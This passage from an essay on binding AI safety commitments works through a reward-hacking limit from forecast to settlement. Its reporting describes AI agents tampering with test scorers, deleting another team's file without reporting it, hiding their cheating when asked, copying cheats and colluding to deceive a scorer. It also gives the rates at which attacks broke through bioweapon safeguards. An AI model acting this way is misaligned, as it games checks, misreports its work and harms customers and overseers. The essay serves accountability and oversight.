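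The table applies such a rule to four of Anthropic's changes, assuming that it had begun training the models concerned before each one.

| Change | What the company knew | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024: testing interval doubled | Its tests had run late | The tests stay on record as late, and the longer interval starts with the next model |
| May 2025: sophisticated insiders excluded | Claude Opus 4 was eight days from release | Opus 4 needs the stricter security, or a recorded breach |
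| February 2026: pause promise dropped | Opus 4.6 was hard to clear | The promise still covers models already in training |
| July 2026: research threshold narrowed | The next Risk Report was about a month away | The report applies the earlier definition to existing models |

None of these would have stopped Anthropic from changing its mind. A milder rule would have been enough in the July case. It would have required the company to report its results under both the old and the new definitions for one round, so that readers could see whether the new wording changed the results.

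With a gate at pretraining, a developer might call a further round of training a new model to escape its old limits, so the limits would have to apply to everything built on the pretrained model. They could then last for years, since pretraining at OpenAI changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. An expiry date, perhaps a year after the gate closes, would prevent that.

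Sometimes a limit will turn out to be plainly wrong after the gate has closed. The developer could then follow the example of the British plant that breaks down, saying at once that it will miss its commitment and why. Recording a miss is less comfortable than issuing a new version of the commitment, but it keeps the original promise visible.

A developer that wants to change a promise about future models could publish the proposed text 60 days before it takes effect. Critics would have time to object while the developer could still revise it, and competitors would know that the change was coming. But competitors might treat a proposal to loosen a promise as permission to loosen their own.

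The wind farm paid $160 because another producer charged that much to take over its obligation. Nobody sells a replacement for a dropped safeguard, so somebody would have to set the fee for loosening a promise, and a flat fee would probably fail. Suppose a security control proves useless and would cost a developer $50 million to maintain. A fee below $50 million would let the developer drop the control, as it should. But in the earlier example, skipping a month of testing was worth $417 million, so the same fee would hardly deter that. A fee high enough to protect the testing would make the developer keep the useless control, which is Karnofsky's complaint about rigid promises. Separating good reasons from bad ones therefore takes a reviewer who can examine them. The developer would then face a delay and the risk that the reviewer publicly disagrees, rather than a fee.

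### A day against a year

A day-ahead schedule has to hold for about a day and a half. The weather forecast may change in that time, but the definition of a megawatt-hour stays the same. A promise about AI may have to last for several generations of models, while researchers are still working out which dangers matter and which safeguards work. Karnofsky's point about bad guesses applies more strongly the longer a promise has to last, and Todd's forecast of the FrontierMath score shows how wrong a careful person can be after little more than a year.

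Electricity suppliers also make promises years ahead, in capacity auctions that PJM designed to run three years before delivery. An owner who sells capacity and then can't build the plant may buy a replacement in later auctions, held at set times as delivery approaches. Suppliers don't commit to an exact quantity in a particular hour until the day before.

AI developers could make their promises firmer in the same gradual way. Two years ahead, a company could publish goals like those in Anthropic's roadmap and revise them freely, giving reasons. A few months ahead, it would name the limits and safeguards for its next model and give notice of any change. Once pretraining began, it could no longer loosen those limits and safeguards. At four major releases a year, these final commitments would usually have to hold for months, and a developer has a reasonable chance of knowing what it is promising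 over that period.

The gate would do little about dangers that take longer to prepare for than a model takes to train. If security against state-level thieves takes several years to build, a developer that sets its limits one model at a time can postpone that work at every gate without breaking a promise. Only a longer commitment would prevent this, and it would have to cover something the developer controls, such as its annual security spending.

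## A worked AI commitment, from forecast to settlement

In this example, a developer promises a limit on how often its next model will cheat on a test that another company runs. The test is real, but the developer, its forecast, its charges and its results are invented.

### The test

Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes AI agents that write fixed answers to the automated tests meant to check their work, or tamper with the tests.

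On 1 December 2026 the AI security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. The tracker includes cheating rates for 20 models, ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

Gray Swan tests each model on 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats every variant five times. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that undermines the goal, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one case, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using and finished without reporting it. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios.

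The developer needs an outside test because it can't rely on asking the model. CyberScoop reported that in the UK AI Security Institute's own study of cheating, models "did not reliably report this behavior when asked". *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models 475 runs each on hacking tasks and found cheating rates from 7.8% to 14.1%. The institute used different tasks and its own definition of cheating, so a promise that a model will cheat "less than 7% of the time" means little unless the developer names the test.

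Gray Swan pays for its public tests and keeps editorial control over the results, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). It also sells private tests to AI developers. A developer that uses Gray Swan as its meter should therefore disclose how much it pays the company for other work.

### Wording the promise

Small changes in wording can substantially change a model's cheating rate. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra that he was evaluating its ability to play chess and made a chess engine available. Astra used the engine in all 20 games. Hoang thought a model trained to use tools might reasonably count them as part of its ability, so he added a definition that limited "ability" to the model's own reasoning. Astra then played five games without using the engine.

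*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks with three sets of instructions. Four models cheated more when told not to, but the overall cheating rate fell from 33.0% with the ordinary instructions to 8.5% with the strictest, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure.

The developer's promise therefore has to specify the instructions, the definition of cheating, the number of runs and the version of the test. Gray Swan already has a version 2.0 of one of its other tests, so a name alone may not identify the same test a year later. Before pretraining starts, the developer deposits a dated copy of the promise with a trusted outsider. After that, the developer can lower its limit but can't raise it.

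### From forecast to limit

The developer's median forecast is that its next model will cheat in 4% of runs. The 10th and 25th percentiles are 1% and 2%, and the 75th and 90th are 7% and 12%. Such a wide range is reasonable because the rate can change a lot between models. In Gray Swan's test, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and the later Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, so a forecast of no change would have been off by 10 percentage points.

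The developer agrees to pay $3 million for each percentage point the result is above its limit and $1 million for each point below it. Without the second charge, the developer could promise a limit of 100% and never pay anything.

By the quantile rule from the section on forecasting, the result should have a 3 / (3 + 1) = 75% chance of staying below the limit, so the best limit is the 75th percentile, or 7%. If the regulator raises the charge for exceeding the limit to $9 million, the probability becomes 9 / (9 + 1) = 90% and the best limit rises to 12%.

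The table gives the developer's expected cost for three limits, assuming that results range from 0% to 20% and are spread evenly between neighbouring percentiles.

| Limit | Average excess | Average unused room | Cost at $3 million to $1 million | Cost at $9 million to $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.4 points | 1.0 points | $8.2 million | $22.6 million |
| 7% | 1.3 points | 2.9 points | $6.7 million | $14.3 million |
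| 12% | 0.4 points | 7.0 points | $8.2 million | $10.6 million |

When the regulator tripled the penalty, the commitment became less strict, even though the model was the same. To increase the financial stakes while keeping the limit at 7%, the regulator would have to triple both charges.

### Preparing for a miss

The charges don't help a customer whose work the model has spoiled, so the developer also needs people and monitoring systems to catch cheating. Suppose customers give the model 100,000 tasks a day, and it cheats as often as it does in the test. At the 7% limit, 7,000 of those tasks would involve cheating. To be ready for the 90th percentile of its forecast, which is 12%, the developer needs enough capacity to deal with 12,000.

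When agents work in teams, rejecting bad work may not stop other agents from copying it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents, many of which could see their teammates' submissions. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, and most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

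Monitors would therefore have to remove a cheat from the shared record before other agents saw it. A cheating rate measured on agents working alone could also be far too low for teams. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, according to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive a test's automatic scorer.

### Settling the result

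The promise has a tolerance band of two percentage points on each side of the limit, so the developer pays only for the part of a result that falls outside 5% to 9%. Under the table's assumptions, the band lowers the best limit only slightly, from 7% to about 6.9%.

| Result | Distance from the limit | Part outside the band | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 points below | 0 | $0 |
| 9% | 2 points above | 0 | $0 |
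| 10% | 3 points above | 1 point | $3 million |

Like the fines described earlier, a $3 million charge is too small to affect a leading developer's decisions, so real charges would have to be much larger. Raising both charges by the same factor would not change the best limit, which depends on their ratio, but it would give the developer more reason to avoid missing that limit.

The scheme also has a more basic flaw, which is that it rewards accurate forecasts, even of bad behaviour. If the model cheats in only 3% of runs, the developer pays $2 million for unused room, but if it cheats in 9%, the developer pays nothing. Yet a model that cheats less than expected causes no trouble, unlike a surplus of power. A developer that knew its model would cheat half the time could promise 50% and pay nothing.

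A better scheme would charge for the limit. The developer would pay $1 million for each point of the limit when it made the promise, and later $4 million for each point by which the result exceeded the limit. Raising the limit by a point would cost $1 million and save up to $4 million if the result exceeded the original limit. The developer would therefore raise the limit until the chance of exceeding it fell to one in four, which again happens at 7%. But a lower cheating rate would never cost it money, and a developer that expected its model to cheat less could pay less by choosing a lower limit.

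A tolerance band would serve no purpose under this scheme. If the developer owed nothing for the first two percentage points above the limit, it would promise 5% instead of 7% and still begin paying at 7%.

### Sampling error and the tolerance band

A model's measured cheating rate depends partly on luck. For a measured rate *p* in *n* independent runs, the 95% margin of error is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √[*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*]

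With a rate of 9% in 1,000 runs, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.09 × 0.91 / 1,000) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 points, which is nearly as wide as the two-point tolerance. The model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7.2% to 10.8%.

Runs in the same scenario aren't independent, because some scenarios tempt an agent much more than others. If *m* is the number of runs in each scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between them, the margin grows by a factor of

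√[1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*]

A thousand runs in 25 scenarios make 40 runs each. If runs in the same scenario have a correlation of 0.2, the margin widens by a factor of √8.8 ≈ 3, to 5.3 points. The correlation is invented, but the result is realistic. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing language models, cites earlier work showing that standard errors can more than triple once researchers account for repeated runs of the same item. Opus 5.5's measured rate was 4.1%, and Faisal reports that Gray Swan's 95% interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

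Repeating the same scenarios more often would barely narrow the margin, which in this example would still be 5.0 points with unlimited runs. Spreading the original 1,000 runs over 100 scenarios would cut it to 3.0 points.

If the runs were independent, a model with a true rate of exactly 7% would score above 9% less than 1% of the time. With the runs grouped in 25 scenarios, it would do so about 20% of the time. The developer could avoid charges caused by chance by agreeing to pay only when the whole margin of error lies above 7%, but then it could pay nothing even if the model scored 12%. Charging on the measured rate is simpler, and mistakes are tolerable as long as a single charge can't ruin the company.

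These wider margins apply if the 25 scenarios are a sample of the work agents do in general. If the developer promises a rate for exactly these 25 scenarios, the margin is no more than about 1.8 points, because the choice of scenarios then adds no uncertainty. That promise is easier to settle, but it reveals less about how the model will behave for customers.

### Checking the result and handling changes

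Gray Swan keeps its test scenarios private so that they stay out of training data. The developer could still train its model on similar ones, and the model might recognise the test. Anthropic also warns that one model may appear to misbehave less than another because testers haven't found the setup that brings out its bad behaviour.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a check. Models that rarely cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions, according to the paper's conference summary. An auditor could therefore add some harder scenarios and examine a random sample of the model's real work. If the model cheated in 6% of test runs and 20% of real tasks, the developer would have kept its promise but should use a different test for its next promise.

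Halfway through training, early tests show a cheating rate of 11%. The developer can't raise its limit to 12%, because pretraining has already begun. It can train the model further, delay the release, or announce that it expects to miss the limit and accept the charge. If Gray Swan replaces the test before the model is ready, it could run both versions once. The result from the old version would determine the payment, and the result from the new one would give the developer a starting point for its next forecast.

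### The same steps for a weapons promise

The developer also promises not to release any model that can give serious help with a mass-casualty weapon unless safeguards are in place.

| Step | Limit on cheating | Weapons promise |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Share of runs with cheating | Whether the model gives serious help |
| Forecast | A range of rates | The chance that the ability appears |
| Level | The 75th percentile | No acceptable rate of breaches |
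| Tolerance | Two points either way | None, but a buffer below the danger level |
| Reserves | Capacity to catch and correct bad work | Safeguards that work before release |
| Settlement | A charge for each point | No payment can undo the harm |
| Checking | Repeat the test and sample real work | Test the safeguards as released |
| Changes | No loosening after pretraining starts | The same |

The method's first problem is measurement, because an uplift study may leave it unclear whether a model helps at all. It would be safer to require safeguards unless testing has ruled out the danger.

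The quantile rule also fails for dangerous capabilities. A developer that sets its cheating limit at the 90th percentile expects to exceed it with one model in ten. At four major releases a year, that is about once every two and a half years, which customers could probably tolerate. But nobody would accept unprotected releases that often if the models could help build a weapon.

The developer could compare costs instead. Suppose safeguards cost $500 million, and releasing a dangerous model without them would cause an average of $100 billion in harm. The safeguards are then worth building if the model has more than a 0.5% chance of being dangerous. But a forecaster with data from only a handful of past models can't reliably tell a 0.2% chance from a 1% chance. A poor forecast here could leave the public without protection, whereas in the cheating example it costs the developer a few million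 dollars. The developer therefore shouldn't let this decision depend on such a precise estimate.

Settlement fails too, partly because the developer couldn't pay for a catastrophe and partly because a breach may do no visible damage for years. The absence of an attack so far therefore doesn't show that the developer kept its promise. But an auditor can check whether the promised safeguards were working on the day of release.

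Outsiders can test safeguards repeatedly. On the tracker, one attempt to get help with a biological weapon broke through GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards 2.9% of the time and Gemini 4 Neon's 6.2% of the time. A developer could promise a limit on this rate and settle it like the cheating limit, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 2.9% chance, the chance of at least one success in 24 attempts would be

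1 − (1 − 0.029)²⁴ ≈ 0.51

Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker can learn from failures or be stopped repeatedly by the same defence. InternetUA reports that Gray Swan found biological and chemical safeguards weakened under sustained pressure. Bypassing safeguards in a test also falls well short of building a weapon. A low success rate is evidence that the safeguards have some effect, but it doesn't show that a determined group would fail.

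Even this test is useful only if outsiders can run it on the finished product. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute had not been able to verify the final version of its safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The developer in the example could promise not to release the model until an independent tester has confirmed that the final version meets a stated standard. The developer controls the release date, so it can keep that promise even if its forecast of the model's abilities is badly wrong.

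### A checklist for a draft commitment

- **Measurement:** Could two strangers with the same records calculate the same result? If not, the draft is missing a definition, a test version or a set of instructions.
- **Independence:** Who runs the test, who pays them, and can the developer stop them from publishing?
- **Forecast:** What range of results does the developer expect, and where in that range is the limit?
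- **Loose promises:** What does the developer lose by promising less? If it loses nothing, the limit will probably be too high to matter.
- **Better results:** Can the developer ever owe more because its model behaved better?
- **Precision:** Is the margin of error, including the effect of grouped runs, smaller than the tolerance band?
- **Reserves:** Who will deal with the harm if the developer misses its limit, and will they be ready before release?
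- **Changes:** When does the developer lose the right to loosen the promise, and who holds the dated copy?
- **Irreversible harm:** Could a payment repair the damage? If not, the draft needs a condition that an outsider can check before release.
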